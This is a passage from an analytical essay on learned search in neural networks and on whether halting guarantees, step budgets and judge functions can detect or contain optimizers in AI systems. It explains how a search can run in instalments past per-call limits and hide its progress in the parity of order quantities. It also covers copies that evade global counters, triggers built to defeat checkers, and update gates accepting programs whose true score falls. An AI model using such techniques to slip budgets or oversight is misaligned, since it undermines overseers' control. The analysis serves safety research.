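In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves in a single forward pass but a weaker network does not. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should influence its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

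To find out, they used activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece removed. Then they ran it on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered run. When they did this in layer 10 for the square of the player's move after next, the effect on the correct move was like a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, patching the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle had an effect like a drop from 50% to 37%.

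They also found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialized network.

These experiments provide strong evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where looking ahead is useful, and they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed up on both points. It found signs that the network processes several alternative lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but the network's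 behaviour varied greatly with the position.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the tests on puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They applied its final output stage to the activations of earlier layers, which shows the move it would have chosen at each point. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead appeared to work normally in these puzzles. The correct solution usually involved a sacrifice, and the later layers replaced it with a safer move. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this bias toward safer moves, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

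That result suggests that finding a search inside a program may not be enough to predict the program's behaviour, because another part of the program may choose a different answer from the one the search finds. The network also combines stored optimization with look-ahead. According to Sandmann and colleagues, its training rewarded it for matching the moves that a much larger tree search preferred, so part of its skill comes from searches that ended before anyone ran the finished network.

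### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

Similar experiments on language models have produced more mixed results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the researchers found candidate rhymes in the model's activations as early as the line break. Anthropic had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) identifies two of the candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and reports that suppressing the representation of "rabbit" changed what the model wrote.

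In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same behaviour in three families of openly available models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme.

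Only one of the three models depends on what is stored at the line break to choose its rhyme, although judging by the probes alone, all three would have seemed to choose it there. The other two apparently go back to the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. The main experiments used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate in Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The 63% figure is therefore rough, but the difference between the models is much clearer.

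Choosing a rhyme early is also only part of planning, because the words before it have to lead up to it. If a model is going to end a line with "rabbit", the earlier words should fit "rabbit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing the rhyme representation in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed the final word, but the words before it often didn't fit the new rhyme. When the researchers gave these unfinished lines to the unaltered models, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the test used only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, and reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

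Some language models clearly prepare a later word within a forward pass, but no general rule covers all models. The couplet experiments don't show a model scoring several possible lines against an objective, so they provide weaker evidence of search than the chess experiments.

### A network that compares routes

The best evidence of search within a fixed computation comes from networks that play Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network's three layers run three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. It also keeps some activations from one move to the next. It learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game.

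In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained small probes to predict, for every square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for the first five turns of a level, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still searching.

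They then tested whether the network uses these routes. They built levels with a short and a long way to push a box, and edited the activations so that the network represented the long way as its plan. Edits to the last layer made the network solve the level by the long way 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for edits of the same size based on random probes. Similar edits to the player's own route worked in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random edits.

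Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out much of the mechanism. The network has groups of activations, which they call path channels, laid out like the squares of the board. Each channel stands for a direction, so a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there should move right. Parts of the network extend a route by spreading these values one square at a time, and walls produce negative values that travel back along the route and weaken it. If two routes for a box conflict, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

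They also gave a more precise answer to the objection about correlates. The earlier probes had drawn partly on activations that merely accompany the plan. Editing the path channels for the player's movement changed its next move as intended in 53.2% of cases, while edits based on probes did so in 20.7%. For boxes, the rates were much closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The main features of the mechanism also appeared in four networks they trained separately.

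Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, before anyone had a clear example. It forms candidate routes, gives them strengths that work much like scores, and keeps the strongest. Someone who requires an explicitly represented objective could still object, because the strengths don't cleanly measure reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the strengths don't reflect a route's length. The network usually prefers short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

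The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but nobody intended it, and it arose in a network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each move. If the wholesaler's program contained such a network, the loop that does this arithmetic would look the same whether training had produced a search or a stored policy that doesn't search.

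## Bounded programs called again and again

The Sokoban network keeps some activations between moves, so it can continue an unfinished search on the next move. Any program can work this way if something runs it repeatedly and gives it back the data it stored.

A per-call bound limits the steps a program may take each time it runs, while a whole-run bound limits the total steps across all the calls in one process. If each call can take up to B steps and there are N calls, the process can take up to N × B steps, so a per-call bound doesn't limit the total unless something also limits N. Total languages, polynomial time limits, and step counters that reset on each run provide only per-call bounds.

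### A search in instalments

The planner with two bounded loops tries 1,048,576 ten-move plans and uses its model 10,485,760 times. Suppose a step counter allows 10,000 steps per call. If only model uses count as steps, that is enough for 1,000 plans. The program can still finish the search if it takes PLAN, BEST and CHOICE as inputs and returns them as outputs:

```
LOOP 1000
  IF PLAN < 1048576
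    score PLAN, update BEST and CHOICE
    PLAN = PLAN + 1
  END
END
RETURN PLAN, BEST, CHOICE
```

The first call starts with all three registers at zero and returns with PLAN at 1,000, where the second call continues. The 1,049th call tests the last 576 plans, and CHOICE then holds the plan that the original program would have returned. The search takes under 18 minutes at one call a second and just under three years at one call a night. Between calls, the unfinished search takes up only 51 bits: 21 for PLAN, 20 for CHOICE, and 10 for BEST if no score exceeds 1,000.

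A checker that reads this program will find a loop of 1,000 passes with a loop of ten passes inside it. It won't find how many times the program will be called, because the caller decides that.

The same method works for every program, because a caller can run STEP, a single step of a simulated Turing machine, repeatedly until the machine halts. By Kleene's normal form theorem, any program needs only one unlimited loop, and here the caller supplies it. As long as the stored state can grow, a process of bounded calls can compute anything that an unrestricted program can.

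A planner that keeps nothing between calls is much more limited. With 10,000 model uses, it can test all 1,024 five-move plans, which takes 5,120 uses, but testing all six-move plans would take 24,576. It can still drive the vehicle indefinitely by finding the best five-move plan, making the first move, and starting again on the next call. It is a controller in Demski's sense, and it keeps pursuing high scores for as long as something calls it. But extra calls don't let it look further ahead, so a very high score six moves away has no effect on its choice unless the vehicle comes closer or somebody has built the results of an earlier search into the program.

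Deleting a program's files between calls may not make it start from scratch. The wholesaler's program has to read its earlier orders to avoid ordering the same goods twice. It could store one bit per product in those orders by choosing an odd or even number of cases, so 51 products would be enough to save its progress in an unfinished search for a plan.

### Data and codata

Much ordinary software, such as a web server or an operating system, has to respond to every request for as long as it is switched on, rather than stopping after a fixed amount of work.

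In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) proposed that functional languages, in which a program is a set of equations that define functions, should allow only computations that terminate. This would make programs easier to reason about. In an ordinary functional language, a programmer can't assume that e − e = 0, because calculating e might never finish. But Turner saw two obvious disadvantages to his proposal. The language would no longer be Turing-complete, and if all programs terminated, it was unclear how anyone could write an operating system.

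He solved the second problem by separating data from codata. Data are finite, like a number or a list of today's orders, while codata may go on forever, like the stream of requests to a server. An operating system is then a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses. Turner's *Total Functional Programming* (2004) makes the same distinction.

Each type has its own rule for functions that call themselves. A function that works through data may call itself only on a part of its input, so it eventually runs out of input. A function that generates codata must produce a piece of its output before it continues with the rest.

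The blog post *Data and Codata* (2007) illustrates the difference with two ways of adding up numbers. A function that returns the sum of a list would never finish if the list were endless, so the language accepts it only for data. A function that returns the running total after each number can handle an endless list. Starting from 0 and given 3, 5 and 2, it outputs 0, 3, 8 and 10. It may never halt, but each new total takes only a finite amount of work. Atkey and McBride call this property productivity in *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion*.

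Productivity can be awkward to guarantee. A program that lists all the primes has to search for each next prime, and Turner found that the programmer must write in a limit on how far away it can be. Each response then contains a bounded search, like Zimmermann's search up to p! + 1.

The guarantee is also weak as a safety measure. Every response will eventually arrive, but it may take a very long time, since Turner's language can express even the Ackermann function. The stream of responses can continue forever. With codata, a program can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture by testing one even number per response and outputting "none so far" until it finds one, if one exists. A total language with codata therefore allows open-ended search, one of the few things that bounded loops excluded.

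### Paying for each step on a blockchain

Ethereum uses per-call bounds on a large scale. It is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep and check independently. A transaction can also run a program, called a contract, which can store data for later transactions. The contract language has unrestricted loops, so without a bound, an endless loop could hold up every computer that checks the record.

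To prevent this, Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, which count a program's steps but give some steps more weight than others. According to the official documentation page *Gas and fees*, each transaction must set a gas limit in advance, and it pays a basic charge of 21,000 gas before any code runs. Adding a number to the program's temporary working values costs 3 gas, while writing one to a new place in storage costs 22,100. If the gas runs out partway through, the system reverses the contract's changes, but the sender still pays for all the gas.

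*EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed an additional cap of 16,777,216 gas on every transaction. Before the cap, one transaction could use all the gas available for a block, the batch of transactions that the network adds to the record at one time. The upgrade that introduced the cap went live on 3 December 2025, according to Tatum, a blockchain services company.

Rebuffo and Wahrstätter note that users will have to split larger transactions into smaller operations. The planner gets around its limit the same way. If testing a plan costs 2,000 gas, a transaction at the cap can test more than 8,000 plans, and 126 transactions complete the search. The 51 bits of unfinished work fit into one storage slot, which holds 256 bits. A transaction that runs out of gas loses only its own progress, because the results of earlier transactions remain in storage.

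At the documentation's example price of 12 billionths of an ether per unit of gas, the fees for the whole search would be about 25 ether. That will deter someone who expects to gain less than that from the result, but the fees set no fixed limit on the total.

Some other blockchains ban loops altogether. Chepurnoy, Kharin and Meshkov (2018) showed in *Self-Reproducing Coins as Universal Turing Machine* that this doesn't limit what a series of transactions can compute either. On the kind of blockchain they consider, each transaction uses up outputs of earlier transactions and creates new ones. An output contains data and a short script that determines which transactions may use it.

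They used these outputs to run Rule 110, a procedure that repeatedly updates a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. A cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook had proved that Rule 110 is Turing-complete.

The script checks that the new row follows from the old one by Rule 110, and that the new output carries the same script. Each transaction performs one step and imposes the same conditions on the next. A long row would eventually make a transaction too large, so a second version calculates only one cell per transaction. Checking each transaction takes bounded time, while the chain of transactions can continue forever. *Secure compilation of rich smart contracts on poor UTXO blockchains* (2023) applies a similar idea to a complete contract language, spreading each contract over several transactions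 with loop-free scripts.

These scripts can't start the next step themselves, so somebody has to submit the next transaction. Chepurnoy and colleagues therefore count the users who create transactions, and the miners who add them to the record, as part of the machine. *Staged Multi-step UTXO Workflows via Recursive Invariants* (2026) describes another Turing-complete system of this kind and notes that its rules constrain how a chain may continue but don't force it to continue.

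### A counter for the whole run

AI agents raise the same problem, because they typically consist of software that calls a language model in a loop. The software carries out the model's instructions, adds the results to the next input, and calls the model again until it signals that the task is complete. Melo and colleagues point out that such a system has no built-in guarantee of halting, even if a token limit makes every call to the model halt. Their judge function doesn't solve this, because it assesses only a single output of the model. Some methods for improving a model's reasoning add another loop, in which the software suppresses the model's signal to stop reasoning and inserts the word "Wait" to make it continue.

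They propose two remedies. One is a global execution counter, which keeps counting across calls and eventually stops the whole system. The other is to design the model to reach a final state that it can't leave, whatever input follows. For example, after a certain number of steps, a hidden counter inside the model could replace every output with the same final value. Inserting "Wait" would then only produce another stop signal. The system could also end in a small set of states, perhaps about 32, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

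A global counter works well if it covers the whole process. With a total limit of a million model uses, the planner that works in instalments stops after 100 calls and 100,000 plans, where the original planner would stop under the same limit. But anyone who copies its three numbers into a fresh copy of the program, with a new counter, can continue from there. A final state has the same weakness, because it stops only one copy of the model, and another copy may be able to read the first one's notes and continue.

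A bound on the whole run would therefore have to count the steps of every copy, and of every program that a copy starts. Counting only the calls to the main program isn't enough. Suppose 50 programs, none of which contains a loop, each call the next one twice. One call to the first makes the 51st program run 2⁵⁰ times, or about 10¹⁵. Ethereum avoids this problem by counting the gas used by nested calls toward the original transaction's gas limit. The count would also have to include code that the program writes for others to run. In Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, for example, generated code tried to create an extra language-model object, which a counter attached only to the original object would have missed.

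Programs that only react to the output can also do part of the search. Suppose the favoured supplier runs software that reads the wholesaler's orders each morning and replies with discounts. If the wholesaler's program bases its next order on these discounts, the two systems could search together for profitable combinations. The total number of steps would then include the supplier's, which the wholesaler's staff cannot count.

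People are even harder to include. A clerk who types last night's three numbers into the program every morning does the same job as a storage slot. The staff could count how often the clerk does this, but they couldn't count the clerk's thinking in steps. If the program prints a question and the clerk spends a day finding the answer, the process gains a day's work that no step counter records. The staff can only limit how often such answers go back into the program and how much information each one contains.

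The wholesaler also needs orders every night for years, so any fixed budget will eventually run out. Then either the program must stop ordering or the staff must renew the budget. If they renew it without clearing the stored state, the budget becomes a per-call bound again, with each budget period as one long call. A budget of 3.65 million model uses a year, for example, would let the planner finish its search in the third year. To keep the budget periods separate, the staff would have to clear everything the program had stored, including anything it had encoded in its orders.

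## What can be decided about programs that always halt

A language in which every program halts might still be useful even if it can express optimizers, as long as it makes them easy to find. The recognition claim is that if every program in a language halts, a checking procedure can identify the ones that contain an optimizer.

A guarantee of halting makes some questions easy. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program returns 0 when given 0, because the program may never halt. A LOOP program always halts, so anyone can answer the question by running it on 0 and checking the result. Some LOOP programs have this behavioural property and others lack it, so Rice's theorem, under which no such property is decidable for programs in general, fails for total languages.

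The number of runs needed may depend on the program. *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primite recursive functions* (Matos, 2015) gives the example of asking whether a program's outputs for 1, 2 and so on up to n are all prime, where n is its output for 0. If the first run returns 12, twelve more runs give the answer, and each is certain to end.

In both examples, a finite number of runs is enough. But the wholesaler's staff want to know whether any input would make their program favour the supplier.

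### An optimizer that starts only if another program halts

Take any Turing machine M, starting from a blank tape, and put it into this program:

```
LOOP T
  STEP
END
IF HALTED
  run the planner
END
```

T is the program's input. STEP simulates one step of M using the arithmetic described earlier, and HALTED is 1 if M has stopped. The planner can be the one with two bounded loops or any other optimizer that LOOP can express. If M hasn't stopped after T steps, the program returns 0.

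This program halts on every input, since it runs the first loop T times and then runs the planner at most once. If M stops after 5,000 steps, the planner starts whenever T is at least 5,000. If M runs forever, the planner never starts. A procedure that could always tell whether such a program starts its planner on some input would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

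For example, M could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and a correct checker would then settle the conjecture. Computers have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and M takes at least one step per number it tests, so no input below 10¹⁸ can start the planner. If T were the total number of cases the wholesaler has ever ordered, no realistic test would start it.

The same argument works for behavioural properties. If the planner always returns a number other than 0, no procedure can decide whether the program ever returns a value other than 0.

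The argument also works for programs that must finish in polynomial time, if T is the number of symbols in the input rather than a number written in those symbols. The number of steps in the simulation is then polynomial in the input's length, and the planner adds a fixed number of steps. The argument fails only if a single step limit applies to all inputs, because M can then run only up to that limit.

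The staff can still try T = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If some input starts the planner, they will eventually find it and so prove that the program contains a trigger. If none does, the search will never end, so this method can't prove that a program has no trigger.

Letting the checker flip coins and sometimes make mistakes doesn't let it decide anything that an ordinary procedure can't. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a randomized checker that always halts and is wrong at most a third of the time on every question. An ordinary procedure could work through all the checker's possible sequences of coin flips and take the more probable answer, which would always be right.

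### How much a guarantee of halting helps

In a later paper, Matos compared how hard the same questions are for primitive recursive functions, which LOOP programs compute, and for the functions that unrestricted programs compute. Logicians rank undecidable questions by their form. A Σ₁ question asks whether some example exists, so a search can confirm a yes. A Π₁ question asks whether something holds in every case, so a search can confirm a no. A Π₂ question asks whether for every number there is another with some property, and in general no search can confirm either answer. A question is complete for its level if a procedure that answered it could be used to answer every question at that level.

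| Question | LOOP programs | Unrestricted programs |
|---|---|---|
| Is f(0) = 0? | Decidable | Σ₁-complete |
| Does f give an output for every input? | Decidable (always yes) | Π₂-complete |
| Does f ever return 0? | Σ₁-complete | Σ₁-complete |
| Does f always return 0? | Π₁-complete | Π₂-complete |
| Do f and g agree on every input? | Π₁-complete | Π₂-complete |
| Is f injective (no output occurs twice)? | Π₁-complete | Π₁-complete |
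| Does f return 0 for infinitely many inputs? | Π₂-complete | Π₂-complete |
| Is f surjective (every number is an output)? | Π₂-complete | Π₂-complete |

Whether a program ever favours the supplier is the same kind of question as whether f ever returns 0, and knowing that the program always halts makes it no easier to answer. Matos's proof uses the same idea as the conditional optimizer, with a function that returns 0 if a machine has halted by step t and 1 otherwise.

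Guaranteed halting helps when comparing two programs. If two LOOP programs give different outputs for some input, running both on one input after another will eventually reveal the difference. With unrestricted programs, the comparison could run forever on an input for which one of them never halts. But even for LOOP programs, no procedure can always confirm that a complicated program does the same thing as a simple one.

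The result for injectivity follows from the one about zeros. Given a function f, let g(0) = 0. For every n ≥ 1, let g(n) = n if f(n − 1) is not zero, and g(n) = 0 otherwise. If f starts 4, 7, 0, 5, then g starts 0, 1, 2, 0, 4, and 0 occurs twice. So g is injective exactly when f never returns 0, and a checker for injectivity could also check whether f ever returns 0.

To show how hard it is to decide surjectivity, Matos lists all pairs of an input x and a step number t. He lets f(n) be the number of pairs among the first n for which a given machine halts on x at exactly step t. This count never skips a number, so f reaches every number exactly when the machine halts on infinitely many inputs. Deciding whether a machine does so is Π₂-complete.

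Undecidability doesn't require loops. Matos notes that for every LOOP program, there is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that equals zero for some values of its variables exactly when the program returns 0 for some input. This follows from the work of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, who proved that no procedure can decide for every such polynomial whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A program could read a few numbers, add and multiply them according to a fixed formula, and start the planner if the result is zero. No procedure can decide for every program of this kind whether any input starts the planner. For example, a program might start its planner if x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, where the inputs may be negative. Nobody knew whether any input would do this until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution with three 17-digit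 numbers.

### What the text of a program adds to its outputs

In his 2015 notes, Matos conjectured that any behavioural property of LOOP programs that can be decided by reading the program can also be decided by running it and looking only at its outputs.

*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) describes properties for which this is false. In a simple version, a function f has the property if, for every n, some LOOP program of length at most n gives the same outputs as f for the inputs 0 to n − 1.

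Suppose the staff have a program for f that is 500 symbols long. It matches f on every input, so K(n) can't exceed 500, and the condition holds for every n from 500 upwards. That leaves 499 cases. For each, a checker can list every LOOP program of at most n symbols, run them all on the first n inputs, and see whether any of them matches f. The check always finishes because every LOOP program halts.

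Someone who can only run the program can never be sure that it has the property. However many outputs they have seen, the next might be a number so large that no program of the permitted length produces it. Such numbers exist because only finitely many programs have that length.

The checker used the text to run the program and to get an upper limit on the length of a program for f. Hoyrup proved that, for any behavioural property, the text of a program adds nothing else. Suppose a checker can decide such a property from a program's text. A second checker, which can run the program and is given only the fact that it is at most 500 symbols long, could list every program up to that length and apply the first checker to each. Meanwhile, it would keep comparing their outputs with the unknown program's and discard any program whose outputs differ. The unknown program is on the list and is never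 discarded, so once all the remaining programs have the same verdict, that verdict is correct. This always happens eventually, because programs with identical outputs get identical verdicts and all the others are discarded.

Hoyrup proved that a procedure can confirm every yes for a property exactly when the property can be expressed as a computable list of alternatives, each combining two conditions. The first is that the function's outputs begin with a particular finite list. The second is that K(n) never exceeds some computable limit h(n), which may grow very slowly but must grow without end. A property is decidable when both it and its opposite have this form. The theorem covers polynomial-time functions and any other class of functions whose programs always halt and can be listed by a procedure.

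The theorem doesn't cover how long a check takes. Listing every program of the same length as the wholesaler's would be infeasible, but someone reading the wholesaler's program for an hour might find an obvious trigger. The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's mechanism.

### Checking every possible input

Questions about the behaviour of a program that always halts are decidable if its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, because a checker can run the program on all 2^L possible inputs. For 40 bits, that is about 10¹² runs, which would take 13 days at a million runs a second. For 1,000 bits, it is about 10³⁰¹ runs, which no computer will ever finish.

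If each stock level takes 10 bits, four products take 40 bits and a hundred take 1,000. Any data the program keeps from earlier nights also counts as input.

If T in the conditional optimizer can't exceed 40 bits, checking every input tells the staff only whether M stops within about a trillion steps. They could learn the same from a single run with the largest T, because the planner starts whenever M stops within T steps. Someone who understands a program can often save work this way, but the savings have limits.

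#### Programs without loops

A program can contain L fixed numbers and a target. Each bit of the input determines whether the program adds the corresponding number to a sum. If the sum equals the target, the program starts an optimizer. The test takes only L conditional additions and one comparison, so it needs no loop.

With 40 numbers, there are about 10¹² possible sums. A checker can avoid trying them all by splitting the list into two halves of 20, each with only 1,048,576 possible sums. It sorts the sums of one half, then for each sum of the other half, it searches the sorted list for the amount needed to reach the target. This takes a few tens of millions of operations. With 1,000 numbers, however, each half has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sums, or about 10¹⁵⁰.

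If the numbers are small, the method that found the best load for the lorry also works here. For long numbers, no known method is fast in every case, and because the problem is NP-hard, no checker can settle it in polynomial time for all programs of this kind unless P = NP. The same is true for loop-free programs that combine their input bits using AND, OR and NOT, where nobody knows a general method that is much faster than trying every input.

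These results concern the worst case. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to answer such questions about circuits with many thousands of inputs and gates, because the circuits people design usually have structure that helps the solvers. That is encouraging if the wholesaler's program contains an optimizer by accident, but somebody who wanted to hide a trigger could choose a formula on which SAT solvers do badly.

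#### Programs with limited memory

If a program has loops and m bits of memory, a single run can take up to 2^m steps. Deciding whether it ever starts a given routine is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time method for this would solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. A guarantee of halting doesn't make the problem easier, because any program with m bits of memory can be given another m bits for a counter that stops it after 2^m steps. By then it has either finished or begun to repeat itself.

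### The assumption behind Melo and colleagues' argument

Melo and colleagues argue for decidability using an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers and an input of L bits. The network always halts, so one can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge function to each result. They correctly conclude that alignment is "decidable, though intractable" in this case.

Later, they claim more generally, without repeating the condition on inputs, that guaranteeing an autonomous system will halt also makes its other non-trivial properties decidable. Without that condition, the claim is false. Suppose the judge function approves only the output 0, and the planner never returns 0. The conditional optimizer halts on every input, but it satisfies the judge on every input only if M never halts. Deciding whether it is aligned would therefore require solving the halting problem.

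Many real systems meet the condition. A language model, for example, can read only a limited number of tokens. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and it reads at most 1,000 at a time, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

A fixed limit on steps also meets the condition, even if the input can be any length. A program that reads at most one bit per step and stops after B steps can respond to at most B bits, so 2^B cases cover everything it can do. The recognition claim is therefore true in principle for behavioural properties of programs with a fixed step limit. But Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of 2⁸⁰ steps, and the number of cases would then have more than 10²³ digits.

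They propose two ways to avoid this work. The first uses the fact that many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and compute a linear function within each one, so a checker could go through the regions instead of the individual inputs. This may help with small networks, but the number of regions can also grow exponentially.

The other proposal is a filter. The judge function checks each output of the network, and if it rejects one, the system instead returns a harmless output that the judge is known to accept. The judge runs once per use, however many inputs are possible. The filter needs the guarantee of halting, because the judge can't check an output that never arrives.

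A filter removes the need to recognize optimizers, provided the judge function is right. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this function is the main practical difficulty. If the wholesaler's judge accepts every order that looks sensible, it will also accept sensible-looking orders that an optimizer chose to favour a supplier.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and a single program

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI systems to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere. His main argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as ten towns and the roads that connect them. Statements like "every town has a road to another town" are true in some of these structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide,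 for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures.

The proof describes the run of a Turing machine M as a table, with one row for each moment and one column for each cell of the tape. A single logical statement can require that the first row shows the starting position, that each later row follows from the one before it by M's rules, and that M halts in some row. If M halts, its finished table is a finite structure in which the statement is true, and otherwise no such structure exists. A procedure that decided whether the statement's negation is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

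Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify in general that a safety property holds on all possible finite hardware. But he also states that any one fixed finite structure can be checked by exhaustive search, so his result doesn't contradict the argument from 2^L inputs. The wholesaler has one program and one computer with fixed memory, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't make questions about that combination undecidable.

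A similar difficulty arises for one fixed program if its inputs can have any length, because each length gives another finite case and the staff want an answer that covers all of them. The conditional optimizer shows this more directly, where T corresponds to the number of rows in the table.

Gumbau Mezquita considers all finite configurations because an AI system may modify itself, so a guarantee has to cover its later versions too. If the system's code and data have to fit in a fixed memory, checking every possible memory state and input covers all of those versions. But if each version can be larger than the last, version T could simulate a program M for T steps and start an optimizer if M has halted. No procedure can then decide in every case whether all future versions will be harmless.

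The staff could still check one version at a time. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can determine in advance whether a system will remain safe after its next modification. His proof applies Rice's theorem and requires a program that never gives any output, but no such program can be written in a total language. If each version writes its successor's text, and both the writing and the successor are certain to halt, the staff can test the successor on all 2^L inputs before it controls any orders. This would be practical for a small L.

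He also argues that even one fixed structure can be too hard to check, because the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. But PSPACE-hardness describes how the work grows across a whole family of problems, so it doesn't show that any single program is hard to check. He further claims that if P and PSPACE differ, some of these problems require at least exponential time. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and there are running times between polynomial and exponential. His practical point still holds, because a system with a megabit of memory has far too many states to check one by one.

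### A bounded score that rises while the true score falls

Moser and colleagues study a related problem in which an AI system proposes changes to itself and an automated gate accepts or rejects them. The gate might be a set of tests or another model that reviews code. Ideally, it would accept every real improvement and nothing else. They prove that no gate that always halts can do this for unrestricted programs. The proof resembles Turing's. A proposed program can run the gate on its own text, then perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

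They then limit the number of proposals, the time for generating each one, and the number of steps for testing it. Within these limits, the gate can generate and test every proposal. If any proposal scores better than the current program under the step limit, the gate finds one, and it never accepts a proposal that doesn't score better. The self-defeating program no longer works, because it would have to run the gate within the step limit, and the gate takes longer than that to run its tests.

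The limits may differ from program to program, as long as the gate can calculate them beforehand. For LOOP programs, even the enormous bounds that Meyer and Ritchie calculated would qualify. Given enough time, a gate could therefore score any finite set of tests correctly in a total language.

With a lower limit, repeated updates can make a program worse. Suppose there are six tasks, and the bounded score counts correct answers that arrive within the step limit. The true score counts all correct answers, however long they take. Moser and colleagues' construction then gives these four programs:

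| Program | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The gate accepts all three updates because the bounded score rises each time, but the true score falls from six to three. With more tasks, the same thing can happen over more rounds. All four programs halt on every task, and none has to run the gate or deceive anyone.

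A gate with a higher step limit would detect the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend using a low limit for routine checks and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a higher one. They leave open how quickly a program could get worse if whatever proposes the updates adapts to that schedule.

This failure occurs only if the step limit is lower in testing than in use. If the wholesaler's program has to stop after the same number of steps every night, a slow answer is as useless as a wrong one, and the updates are real improvements. But updates can cause similar losses in anything the score leaves out. If the staff test whether orders arrive on time and fit the budget, a series of updates could improve both while steadily increasing one supplier's share.

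### What the staff would have to define

Suppose the wholesaler's program took 40-bit inputs and the staff recorded its output for every one. They could use the complete table to answer any question about the program's behaviour that they could state exactly. To decide whether the program is goal-directed, they would first have to choose a definition of "goal-directed".

They could use MacDermott and colleagues' score. They would have to name a goal, such as increasing one supplier's sales, and describe how orders affect those sales. They would also have to decide how often each situation occurs and how high a score should count as goal-directed. If there are finitely many situations, a program could calculate the score to any accuracy they want. If they named a different goal, such as keeping storage costs low, the same table could get a very different score.

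The staff could instead define an optimizer by what happens inside the program, but a programmer can make a program's text give almost no information about what the program does.

A checker can apply the chosen definition correctly in every case and still be of little use if that definition is wrong. Melo and colleagues avoid this choice by assuming that somebody has already written the judge function. To write one for the wholesaler, the staff would have to specify how much business one supplier should get under any combination of stock levels, prices and earlier orders.

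## Restrictions that do exclude search, and what they cost

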